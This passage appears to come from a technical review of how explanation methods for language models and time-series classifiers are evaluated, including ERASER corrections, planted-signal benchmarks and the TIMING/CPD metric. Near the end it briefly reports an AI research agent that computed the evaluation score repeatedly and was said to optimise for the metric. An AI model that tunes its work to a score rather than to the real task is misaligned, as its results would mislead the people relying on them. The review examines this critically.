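This test does not control how many words survive. An attribution with generally high values keeps more of the text, so the output changes less. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all the attributions to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their mean equals a target $\pi$:

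$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, attributions of 0.81 and 0.01 have a mean of 0.41. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$ they become 0.9 and 0.1, which raises the mean to 0.5 and keeps the words in the same ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The table gives soft sufficiency for Llama on IMDb film reviews. Value Zeroing blanks out a token's internal representation and records the effect. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

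| | Words kept, uncorrected | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLift | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

After the correction, random attributions fall from second place to last, while attention and Value Zeroing rise from the bottom two places to the top two. The rank correlation between the uncorrected and corrected scores is about −0.4. Methods had scored well on the uncorrected test mostly because they kept more words.

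The corrected rankings also differ from one model to another. Averaged over the five tasks, DeepLift had the best soft sufficiency on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but on a 70-billion-parameter version it had the worst apart from the random baseline, and attention had the best. The gaps between methods are small, so some of these changes in rank may be noise. Random attributions came last in soft sufficiency on all three models, but they beat at least two explanation methods in soft comprehensiveness on each.

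Grad-ELLM had the best average soft comprehensiveness on all three models, but on the smaller Llama its lead depends on a single task, BoolQ. Scores on BoolQ range from about 1.6 to 2.4, compared with less than 1 on the other tasks, so they dominate the average. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLift. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and data set, based on the same scores they use to compare it with other methods.

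On SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, most methods did better than chance only when the test kept at least about half the words. Huang and Chan do not know whether the model needs that much context or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

Huang and Chan did not test LIME, so their results don't show whether its lead in ERASER holds for their models. In ERASER, the gradient scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness on all seven data sets. In Huang and Chan's averages, it did so for the smaller Llama but not for Mistral or the larger Llama. The comparison is loose because ERASER used a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, while Huang and Chan used the last attention layer of a transformer.

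*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also deletes the same number of tokens for each explanation when it compares explanations that select single tokens with those that select longer spans. It counts how often the predicted class changes instead of measuring the drop in probability. *DePass* (2025) reports that its method beats other attribution methods on both ERASER scores on several Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

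A model's size does not seem to determine how well methods explain it. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, summarise an earlier comparison of a 13-billion-parameter language model with a 355-million-parameter RoBERTa classifier. Fidelity depended strongly on the data set and the attribution method, but size had no clear effect. In another study they cite, LIME's explanations were more faithful for larger classifiers by several metrics, but not by comprehensiveness.

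Kamp and colleagues trained two transformers on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. No position in the sequence was related to the label, so the classifiers could do no better than chance. The top-ranked tokens were still not spread evenly across positions. For one of the transformers, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token. Such a preference may come from the method or from the classifier, and in a classifier of real text it would be hard to distinguish from evidence for the label.

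A good ERASER score is also weak evidence that a rationale is useful for training. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) finds that human rationales with good sufficiency did not reliably improve a classifier trained with them, and it describes the absolute values of the score as vague. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies normalised versions of both scores to a classifier of cases at the European Court of Human Rights and finds that experts often reject the extracted passages, which is evidence about the passages' plausibility rather than their fidelity.

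Deletion tests have a further problem with language models that write free text. According to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), deleting the relevant sentences from a prompt has a limited effect because the model can produce plausible text from memory. What the model remembers then acts like the second feature in OR, because the deleted sentence may have been enough to produce the answer, but the model can still produce it without that sentence.

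## Synthetic time series with a known signal

Experimenters who generate their own data decide which values carry information about the class, so they can compare an explanation with the signal they planted as well as run removal tests. Time series suit this approach well because a series can be random noise plus a pattern at a known place, and fresh noise can later replace any part of it without leaving a gap. But a network may not use the whole pattern, and scores based on the planted signal often disagree with removal scores.

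### A benchmark of 70 data sets

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated series of 50 variables at 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells each. Every cell started as noise. In most of the data sets, they then added 1 to each cell of an informative region for positive-class series and subtracted 1 for negative-class series.

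The region has ten possible layouts. In "Middle Box" it is a rectangle in the centre, in "Moving Box" the rectangle moves from series to series, and in "Rare Time" it covers only a few time steps. In the two "positional" layouts, the class depends on where the region lies, not on its values. Ismail and colleagues made 70 data sets by combining the ten layouts with seven kinds of noise, from independent Gaussian values to processes in which each value depends on earlier ones.

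They trained LSTMs, transformers and temporal convolutional networks, whose filters slide along the time axis. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%, and compared ten explanation methods with a random baseline.

Ismail and colleagues test an explanation by masking the top-ranked cells until the masked cells account for a given percentage of the total attribution. They replace the masked values with new draws from the noise process, which carry no information about the class and, unlike a grey pixel or a zero byte, are ordinary values for their cells. They conclude that the masked series still follow the training distribution. This is slightly overstated, because every training series contains a complete region, so the network has never seen a half-masked one.

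They also measure precision, the share of the selected cells that are informative, and recall, the share of the informative cells that the explanation selects. Both are weighted by attribution. If $H$ is the set of masked cells, $G$ the set of informative cells and $r_j$ the attribution of cell $j$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{j \in H \cap G} r_j}{\sum_{j \in H} r_j}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{j \in H \cap G} r_j}{\sum_{j \in G} r_j}.$$

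(The sums make sense only if the attributions have the same sign. Evidence for and against a class can cancel, as the next section explains for hospital data.)

Suppose four informative cells have attributions of 6, 1, 1 and 0, and two noise cells have 2 and 0. Masking 80% of the total attribution removes the cells with 6 and 2. Weighted precision and recall are both $6/8 = 0.75$, whereas counting cells would give a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/4. The informative cell with an attribution of 0 does not lower the weighted recall. An explanation that put all its attribution on one informative cell would have perfect weighted recall. Ismail and colleagues compute both measures at several masking levels and report the areas under the curves.

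### Right time steps, wrong variables

The explanations usually found the informative time steps but not the informative variables within them. If one variable had a high attribution at some step, nearly all the others did too. For the LSTM, masking the top-ranked cells reduced accuracy about as fast as masking cells in random order. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the explanation method did.

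The problem appeared only when the input had several variables and the network processed it as a time series. When Ismail and colleagues gave the same kind of series to an ordinary convolutional network as if it were an image, the gradient highlighted the informative cells. They also turned images of handwritten digits into time series. The temporal network's explanations were readable when all 784 pixels formed a single variable, but not when the pixels were split into 2 variables of 392 steps or 28 variables of 28 steps.

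Ismail and colleagues leave the mathematical reason open. Weight sharing may be part of it. If the first layer processes one time step at a time, the gradient for variable $i$ at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{i,t}} = w_i^\top \delta_t,$$

where $w_i$ contains the weights of variable $i$, which are the same at every step, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient that arrives at step $t$, which is the same for every variable. A large $\delta_t$ therefore tends to raise the attributions of all the variables at once. In an image network, each filter covers only a few neighbouring rows, so the arriving gradient can differ between variables. This account does not explain why occlusion also failed, since occlusion uses no gradients.

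Low recall can also mean that a network needs only a small part of the signal. With independent Gaussian noise, each informative cell has a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of $n$ such cells has a mean of $\pm n$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. Its sign therefore gives the correct class with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $n = 3$ this is 95.8%, so a network could pass the 95% threshold using only three of the at least 875 informative cells in the full-size Middle Box.

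### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since most methods found the right time steps, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring time steps and variables separately. Their procedure, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the attributions for the original series.
2. For each time step $t$, set all variables at that step to zero, compute the attributions again, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. The total is the time score $\Delta_t$.
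3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, mask one variable at a time and add up the changes in the same way. The total is the variable score $\Delta_i$. At all other steps it is zero.
4. Give each cell the attribution $\Delta_i \times \Delta_t$.

The table shows what this added to the plain gradient for the temporal convolutional network. Deep SHAP estimates Shapley values using DeepLift and several reference inputs. The accuracy column gives the area under the accuracy curve during masking, and a low value means accuracy dropped quickly.

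| | Middle Box: precision | Recall | Accuracy | Moving Box: precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.90 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.00 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.90 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.05 |
| Rescaled gradient | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.20 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.00 |

Rescaling improved every figure, and precision on Moving Box rose by over 40%. However, a random ranking of the full-size Middle Box would have a precision of at least 0.35. If the figures refer to that version, the plain gradient did no better than chance and the rescaled gradient only slightly better. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, a related method that also adds noise to the input.

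On both data sets, SmoothGrad reduced accuracy faster than Deep SHAP but had lower precision. Ismail and colleagues saw this pattern in most of their experiments, where the methods with the steepest accuracy drop often had the lowest precision and recall. The masking rule may contribute to this pattern. When an explanation spreads its attribution evenly, the rule removes more cells to reach, say, 20% of the total, which lowers both accuracy and precision. Huang and Chan corrected a similar problem in tests of language models by fixing the average share of words that each method keeps.

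The procedure also takes a lot of computation. If it skips 55% of the time steps, it needs $50 + 22.5 \times 50 = 1{,}175$ attribution maps for a series of this size, instead of one. Another version masks each variable over the whole series and needs only 100 maps. *WinTSR* (2024) introduces a later method based on windows of time steps and uses rescaled integrated gradients as one of its baselines.

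The version that needs less computation calculates each cell's attribution by multiplying one number for its variable by one for its time step. This suits the benchmark, because a product can describe a single rectangle exactly, but it would suit many real series less well. If heart rate mattered at night and blood pressure at noon, the product would also highlight heart rate at noon and blood pressure at night.

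### Two scores that disagree

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared planted-signal scores with removal scores on much simpler data. Each series has one variable and 150 steps, and consists of Gaussian noise plus a pattern in a window at a random position. The pattern is a constant shift in level, a bell-shaped pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend.

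Both classes contain the same kind of pattern. In four data sets, it lasts 60 steps, with an amplitude of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the other four, its amplitude is 2, and it lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. Baer and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each data set. Accuracy was at least 90% in every case except InceptionTime on pulses of different amplitude, where it was 72%. The researchers explained the predictions with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion.

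Their removal score is the degradation score, the average gap between two curves that Samek and colleagues used for images. One curve comes from replacing the lowest-ranked time steps first, and the other, which is subtracted from it, comes from replacing the highest-ranked first. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The number of replacements equals the true length of the pattern, and the replacement value is either zero or Gaussian noise.

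The planted-signal score starts from the area $A$ under the precision-recall curve, with every step in the window counted as correct. A random ranking has an expected area equal to $q$, the share of steps inside the window, which is 0.2 for a pattern of 30 steps and 0.4 for one of 60. The normalised area corrects for this:

$$A' = \frac{A - q}{1 - q}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

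Averaged over networks and methods, the planted-signal score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. The two scores also correlated only weakly across individual series, with rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.29 within each class of each data set.

The averages don't show that the removal scores' bias toward class 0 comes mostly from ResNet. The table gives the results for occlusion on sine waves of different amplitude, with noise as the replacement value.

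| | Planted-signal score: class 0 | Class 1 | Degradation score: class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.334 | 0.229 |
| InceptionTime | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.261 | 0.434 |

Occlusion located the class 1 pattern equally well for both networks, but the degradation score ranked class 1 below class 0 for ResNet and above it for InceptionTime.

### Why the scores may disagree

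One possible explanation is that the removal test is at fault. In an earlier study of four real data sets, *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found that removal scores differ between classes. They suggest that a network may associate the replacement value with one class. If a flat stretch of zeros resembles class 1, putting zeros into a class 1 series cannot lower the predicted probability of class 1 much, however good the explanation is.

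One proposed adjustment subtracts a penalty for differences between classes from a method's average score. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their average scores, so a method that scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other has an average of 0.5 and an adjusted score of 0. The adjustment is a useful warning sign, but it also penalises a method that really does explain one class better.

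The network may instead use only part of the planted pattern, in which case accurate explanations would receive lower planted-signal scores. Baer and colleagues concede this possibility in their synthetic study. On the level-shift data, both scores were low, probably because the attributions concentrate on the edges of the window, where the level changes.

A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. A classifier given the window's location needs only 11 of the window's 60 steps to distinguish a constant level of 1 from a level of 2 in Gaussian noise with 95% accuracy. Suppose a network used 12 steps, and an explanation ranked those 12 at the top and the other 138 at random. This explanation would be perfectly faithful, but its normalised area would be only about 0.32, similar to many of the scores that Baer and colleagues report.

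*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general objection that fixing one correct explanation for each input ignores which model is being explained. If one network used the edges of the pattern and another used the middle, the planted-signal score would still judge both explanations against the same answer. The paper also objects to removal tests, because they depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

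The networks may even have used information outside the window. Baer and colleagues standardised the series before training. If they did this separately for each series, the background noise would differ between the classes. A sine wave of amplitude $a$ over 60 of the 150 steps raises the variance of a series from 1 to $1 + 0.2a^2$, which is 1.2 in class 0 and 1.8 in class 1. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves background noise with a standard deviation of 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. In principle, a classifier could identify the class over 90% of the time from the spread of the 90 background values alone.

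Some of the removal results fit this explanation. Zeros make a series less noisy and so more like class 1, which should make class 1 predictions harder to disrupt. On the two sine data sets, using zeros instead of noise shifted the balance of the degradation scores towards class 0 for both networks and all three methods. There was no consistent shift on the pulse data sets, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

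### An experiment to separate the explanations

Deciding between these explanations requires finding out which part of the series each network uses, without relying on either score. Synthetic data make this possible because an experimenter can regenerate a series with exactly the same noise but without the pattern's edges, its middle, or the entire pattern. The training data should include such incomplete patterns so that they are not new to the network. The data sets with different amplitudes are the better choice, since shortening a pattern in the others could turn one class into the other. Dividing all series by the same constant would stop the background from revealing the class.

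If only the edges affect the output, explanations that select the edges are correct and the planted-signal score wrongly penalises them. If the whole pattern matters in both classes and the degradation score still favours class 0, the removal test is flawed. If the output hardly changes when the pattern is removed, neither score measures the right thing.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, ran a similar experiment for a different purpose. They traced the outlines of computer-generated birds and recorded the distance of each point from the centre, which gives a series of up to 1,251 steps. They removed one body part at a time, such as the tail, and traced the outline again. They took the resulting drop in the classifier's output as the true importance of that part. The training data included birds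 with missing parts.

RISE's explanations had an overlap of 0.52 with these true values, where 1 is perfect, and LIME's had an overlap of 0.44. KernelSHAP, which treated every time step as a separate feature, reached only 0.007. The classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63, but the test is still valid because the true values describe what the classifier does, whether or not it is correct.

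Like occlusion, the true values miss body parts that carry redundant evidence. The test may also favour RISE, which works by masking parts of the series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did not compute degradation scores, so their results do not settle the disagreement that Baer and colleagues found.

### Tools and removal tests for real series

The software package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) generates series of noise plus a pattern, records the pattern's position, and computes eight scores, including the share of total attribution that falls inside the pattern's window. It saves researchers from writing their own generators. Baer points out, however, that a planted signal is a valid reference only if the network relies on it, and that high accuracy does not guarantee this when the classes also differ in other statistics. The published example standardises its series too, so the noise level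 may again reveal the class.

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real series, and removal tests can conflict with one another. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of dividing a series into segments, using five data sets and four classifiers. It computes Shapley values for whole segments, which is much faster than treating each time step separately. Segments of equal length usually did as well as the elaborate alternatives or better, and the number of segments mattered more than the position of their boundaries.

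They also found that dividing a segment's value by its length before ranking time steps generally improved the scores when segments differed in length. Suppose a segment of 10 steps has a value of 0.5 and a segment of 2 steps has a value of 0.2. Without the division, the longer segment ranks first. With it, each step in the longer segment gets 0.05 and each step in the shorter one gets 0.1, so the shorter segment ranks first.

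For one classifier of hand movements, two tests gave conflicting results about which replacement value to use in the Shapley calculation. The average series scored better than zeros in a test that replaced steps with values from another class, but worse in a test that injected noise and averages. In the second test, the classifier's accuracy fell and then rose again as the corruption increased, which violates the test's basic assumption. Without a planted signal, Papadeas and colleagues could not independently determine which test was right.

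### How researchers score new explainers

Most recent explainers for time series report precision and recall on planted patterns, but they count cells instead of weighting them as Ismail and colleagues did. *TimeX++* (2024) gives the usual definitions. If $\hat{G}(\tau)$ is the set of cells with an attribution of at least $\tau$, then

$$\mathrm{AUP} = \int_0^1 \frac{|G \cap \hat{G}(\tau)|}{|\hat{G}(\tau)|}\, d\tau, \qquad \mathrm{AUR} = \int_0^1 \frac{|G \cap \hat{G}(\tau)|}{|G|}\, d\tau.$$

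Explainers such as *TimeSAE* (2026) use these two areas together with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve.

AUP and AUR depend on both the scale and the order of the attributions. An explanation that gives 0.9 to every informative cell and 0.8 to every other cell ranks them perfectly and has an AUR of 0.9. If the values are 0.1 and 0 instead, the ranking is still perfect, but the AUR is 0.1. AUPRC depends only on the ranking, so it is easier to interpret.

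AUR and AUPRC can rank explainers differently. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) compares its own explainer with eight others on transformers. On one synthetic data set, integrated gradients has a higher AUR than TimeX, an earlier explainer (0.540 versus 0.094), but a lower AUPRC (0.147 versus 0.248).

CoLaX has the best AUPRC on all four of the study's single-variable synthetic data sets. On one of them it reaches 0.933, compared with 0.641 for *ShapeX* (2025), an explainer that also computes Shapley values for segments. On real electrocardiograms with annotated segments, the lead is small (0.741 to 0.723).

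The planted patterns may exaggerate how well CoLaX explains the classifier. CoLaX chooses its segments with a separate network that learns from the class labels, then queries the classifier for each segment's Shapley value. If the classifier used only the edge of a pattern, CoLaX could still select the whole pattern and give every step in it the same credit. This would raise the planted-signal score, even though half or more of the explanation would cover steps the classifier ignores.

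For real series without annotations, researchers use removal tests instead. *AnchorMoE* (2026) trains a new classifier on the top-ranked 20% of the time steps, so its test, like ROAR, does not score the original classifier.

Many explainers search for a part of the series that preserves the prediction on its own. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the classifier may not need that part. The paper compares three explainers on one series from an epilepsy data set. Each explainer selected half of the series, and all three selections preserved the prediction. Removing TimeX's selection lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS, the paper's own method. TimeX's selection behaves like one feature of an OR, because the classifier could reach the same prediction from the other half of the series.

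## Predicting deaths in intensive care: opposing evidence that cancels in the score

A hospital record usually contains some readings that raise a patient's predicted risk of death and others that lower it. If a removal test deletes both kinds together, their effects can cancel, and an explanation can score poorly even if it includes the most influential readings. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that this flaw has distorted comparisons of explanation methods for time series. They propose a score that avoids it and a new version of integrated gradients.

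The main data set is MIMIC-III, with 22,988 admissions to intensive care. Each record contains 32 clinical measurements, such as lactate level and blood pressure, for each of 48 hours, or 1,536 data points. The classifier is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler recurrent network than the LSTM, and it predicts whether the patient will die in hospital.

### Net and cumulative change

The usual score, much like ERASER's comprehensiveness, is the size of the net change in the prediction from removing the $K$ top-ranked points together.

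Suppose a patient's predicted probability of death is 0.60, the sum of a base of 0.50 and four contributions: +0.30 from a high lactate reading, −0.30 from a reassuring blood pressure, and +0.05 from each of two minor readings. Explanation A ranks the two large contributions first, and explanation B ranks the two small ones first. The table shows the effect of removing each explanation's top two readings.

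| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions removed | +0.30, −0.30 | +0.05, +0.05 |
| Probability at each stage | 0.60, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 |
| Net change | 0 | 0.10 |
| Cumulative change | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The worse explanation scores higher on net change. This example has no interactions, so the problem arises even when contributions just add up. Explanations whose top points all push the prediction in the same direction have an advantage, which Jang and colleagues call a sign-aligning bias.

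Their remedy is to remove the points one at a time and add up the changes. Let $x_k^{\uparrow}$ be the input without the $k$ points that have the largest absolute attributions, and $x_k^{\downarrow}$ the input without the $k$ points that have the smallest. With $F$ as the list of all class probabilities, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD) and the cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) are

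$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \bigl\|F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\bigr\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{CPP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \bigl\|F(x_k^{\downarrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\downarrow})\bigr\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes over the classes. A high CPD is good, because the top-ranked points should matter, and a low CPP is good, because the others should not. For the single class "death", explanation A has a CPD of 0.60 and a CPP of 0.10, and explanation B has the reverse. The formulas also count the equal and opposite change in the probability of survival, which doubles all these figures.

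CPD also helps with XOR at $(1,1)$, where deleting the two features in turn takes the output from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The net change is 0, but the cumulative change for that output is 2.

### The reversal on MIMIC-III

Jang and colleagues compared net and cumulative scores for several methods. Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ are newer time-series explainers that learn which points to select. The accuracy column gives the share of predictions that stayed the same after the top 10% of points were removed, so lower values are better. CPD is calculated for the top 50 points, with each point replaced by zero.

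| | Accuracy (low is good) | CPD (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed value | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by absolute value | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

The two rows for integrated gradients are the best evidence of cancellation, because they use the same attributions and differ only in the order of removal. When points were ranked by signed value, the top ones all supported the predicted class, and removing them changed 14.5% of the predictions. Ranking by absolute value mixed evidence for and against that class among the top points, and removing those changed only 2.6%.

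The order of Extrmask and unsigned integrated gradients reverses between the two columns. ContraLSP and TimeX++ do worse than unsigned integrated gradients on both measures, so the table shows no reversal for them. But with 20% of the points removed, ContraLSP had the best accuracy of the 14 methods tested, at 0.921, and the worst CPD.

The columns also differ in how many points are removed, since 10% of a full record is about 154 points. This difference does not explain why Extrmask and integrated gradients swap ranks. With 10% of the points removed, CPD was 0.549 for integrated gradients and 0.305 for Extrmask.

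Jang and colleagues also found that removing the points that Extrmask and ContraLSP ranked lowest still changed the predictions considerably. They conclude that these methods tend to give zero importance to evidence against the predicted class. Whether this is a fault depends on the user's question. A doctor who asks only what raised the predicted risk does not need the readings that lowered it, and a ranking by signed value is the right one to test for that question.

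*TimeSliver* (2026) also avoids cancellation by testing positive and negative evidence separately. It tests positive attributions by retraining the model on the top-ranked time points, and negative ones by masking the 2% or 5% of time points with the strongest negative attributions. The retraining is open to the main objection to ROAR, that the test evaluates a different network from the one being explained.

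### How TIMING works

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients shrinks all the readings in a record together. Jang and colleagues object that the relations between readings stay intact along the whole path, so the method never observes what happens when they break down. The shrunken records may also be out-of-distribution inputs. TIMING (Temporality-Aware Integrated Gradients) leaves random stretches of the record at their original values:

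1. Choose random segments to keep, by default 50, each covering 10 to 48 consecutive hours of one measurement. Segments can overlap, and on average they cover a little over half of a MIMIC-III record.
2. Multiply all the other points by a fraction $\alpha$ and compute the gradient.
3. Repeat this for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, with new segments each time.
4. Average each point's gradient over the steps in which it was not kept, and multiply the average by the point's value.

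In symbols, the attribution of point $i$ is

$$r_i = x_i \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z_\alpha) \,\Big|\, i \text{ not kept}\right] d\alpha,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the partly shrunken record and the average is over the random segments.

TIMING's attributions no longer add up to the change in output, so they lose completeness. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, suppose that while one feature shrinks, the other keeps its value half of the time. The gradient for $x_1$ averages 1 when $x_2$ is kept and 0.5 when both shrink, so each feature receives 0.75 and the total is 1.5 instead of 1. For the OR function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, each feature receives 0.25. Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5 in both cases, so TIMING distinguishes the two functions and integrated gradients does not.

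On MIMIC-III, TIMING raised the CPD for 50 points from 0.342 to 0.366. A version that keeps random single points instead of segments reached 0.350 to 0.354, so segments account for roughly half of the gain. Jang and colleagues tried twelve settings. The defaults scored highest, but all twelve beat integrated gradients.

The next table gives the CPD on six data sets with 10% of the points removed and zero as the replacement value.

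| | TIMING | Integrated gradients | Extrmask | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.597 | 0.549 | 0.305 | 0.074 |
| PAM (activity sensors) | 0.602 | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.070 |
| Boiler faults | 1.578 | 0.752 | 0.400 | 0.208 |
| Epilepsy | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| Wafer (chip production) | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Freezer (power use) | 0.409 | 0.405 | 0.176 | 0.216 |

TIMING's lead over integrated gradients is large on the boiler and wafer data but at most about one and a half standard errors on the other four data sets. When the replacement values are averages instead of zeros, the lead on MIMIC-III almost disappears (0.250 to 0.243), and Gradient SHAP ties TIMING at 0.250. The evidence that integrated gradients outperforms Extrmask and TimeX++ is much stronger than the evidence that TIMING outperforms integrated gradients.

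TIMING also came first when Jang and colleagues replaced the GRU with a convolutional network or a transformer. But the scores depend heavily on the classifier. For 50 points, integrated gradients scored 0.342 on the GRU, 0.103 on the transformer and 0.925 on the convolutional network. Like the ERASER scores, CPD is useful for comparing methods on one classifier but not for comparing classifiers.

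Two synthetic data sets gave mixed results. On one, ContraLSP recovered much more of the planted signal than TIMING but had a lower CPD (0.158 versus 0.208), so ranking the methods by a removal score again gave the opposite order to ranking them by recovery of the planted signal.

### What the cumulative score adds up

Jang and colleagues warn that a method could inflate its CPD by alternating between positive and negative points. The order within the top $K$ makes no difference if contributions add up, but it does if the classifier converts a total score $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose four readings contribute +3, +3, −3 and −3 to $s$, so the probability is 0.5. Because the readings tie in absolute value, the same attributions allow them to be removed in any order. Alternating between the signs, starting with a positive reading, moves the probability back and forth between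 0.5 and 0.05, for a cumulative change of 1.81. Removing both positive readings first gives a total of only 1.00, because the first removal takes the probability close to 0 and the second has little further effect.

The score also includes changes in the prediction caused by unnatural inputs. Suppose a classifier responds to sudden jumps in blood pressure, and the patient's pressure was steady for two hours. Replacing the first reading with zero creates a jump, and the prediction might fall from 0.60 to 0.30. Replacing the second could remove the jump and bring the prediction back to 0.60. The cumulative change is 0.60, the same as for the two opposing readings in the first example, although neither reading was strong evidence by itself. A random baseline would help show how much of a typical CPD comes from such changes, but the results tables in *TIMING* do not include one.

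TIMING also resembles the metric. The metric removes 50 points, leaving about 97% of a MIMIC-III record unchanged, and TIMING likewise computes its gradients with much of the record unchanged, whereas integrated gradients scales down every value. As with LIME in ERASER's deletion tests, this resemblance may account for some of TIMING's lead.

### Tests and uses in 2026

*What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) provides evidence for this from other tests. Lan, Shao and colleagues explained two detectors that find actions in videos and predict each action's class, start and end. One test removes a block of time steps from the intact video, and another restores the block to a video whose content they have replaced. The score is the correlation between the block's total attribution and the change in output.

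TIMING did worse than integrated gradients on every measure for the predicted class. For one detector on a set of kitchen videos, its correlation in the removal test was 0.41, compared with 0.62 for integrated gradients. Lan and colleagues say this is partly because the default segments leave many time steps of short videos without any attribution. For the start and end times, TIMING beat integrated gradients in the removal test in all four combinations of detector and data set, but it was mostly worse in the restoration test. Lan and colleagues point out that TIMING, like the removal test, keeps most of the video in place. CPD is also a removal test, so a high CPD does not guarantee a good result when most of the input is missing.

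Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) adopted CPD in a May 2026 revision of *Time series saliency maps*. Their method applies integrated gradients to components of a series, such as its frequencies, instead of its time steps. With averages as replacement values, a variant based on the cepstrum (a transform of the logarithm of the frequency spectrum) scored 0.795 on the epilepsy data, compared with 0.057 for TIMING. This fourteenfold lead is hard to interpret because CPD does not account for how much each removal changes the input. Removing a frequency component alters every time step, whereas removing a point alters only one. Kechris and colleagues call for evaluation beyond a single masking protocol.

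An AI agent has also used CPD as a target. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents the data and scoring code of published papers but withheld the papers' methods. In one of several runs, an agent based on GPT-5 beat TIMING overall on the activity data. It scored higher than TIMING when the replacement values were averages (0.589 to 0.463) but lower when they were zeros (0.525 to 0.602), for a mean of 0.557 compared with TIMING's 0.533. The agent computed the score 13 times during the run.

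The agent's method smooths the attributions over time and sets negative ones to zero. Garikaparthi and colleagues write that setting them to zero "directly optimizes for the CPD metric". That is doubtful, because discarding evidence against the prediction helps with net change, and on MIMIC-III ranking by signed value gave a lower CPD than ranking by absolute value. A simpler possible explanation is that the classifier changed. The agent combined results from a GRU and a convolutional network, and on MIMIC-III integrated gradients scored nearly three times as high on a convolutional network as on a GRU.

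Other researchers still remove the top points together. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an extended version of TimeX++ and tests it by masking the top 10% of points. The comparison includes a random baseline but not TIMING. On the wafer data, with masked points set to zero, the classifier's performance was 0.400 after masking the points TimeX++ chose and 0.992 after masking random ones.

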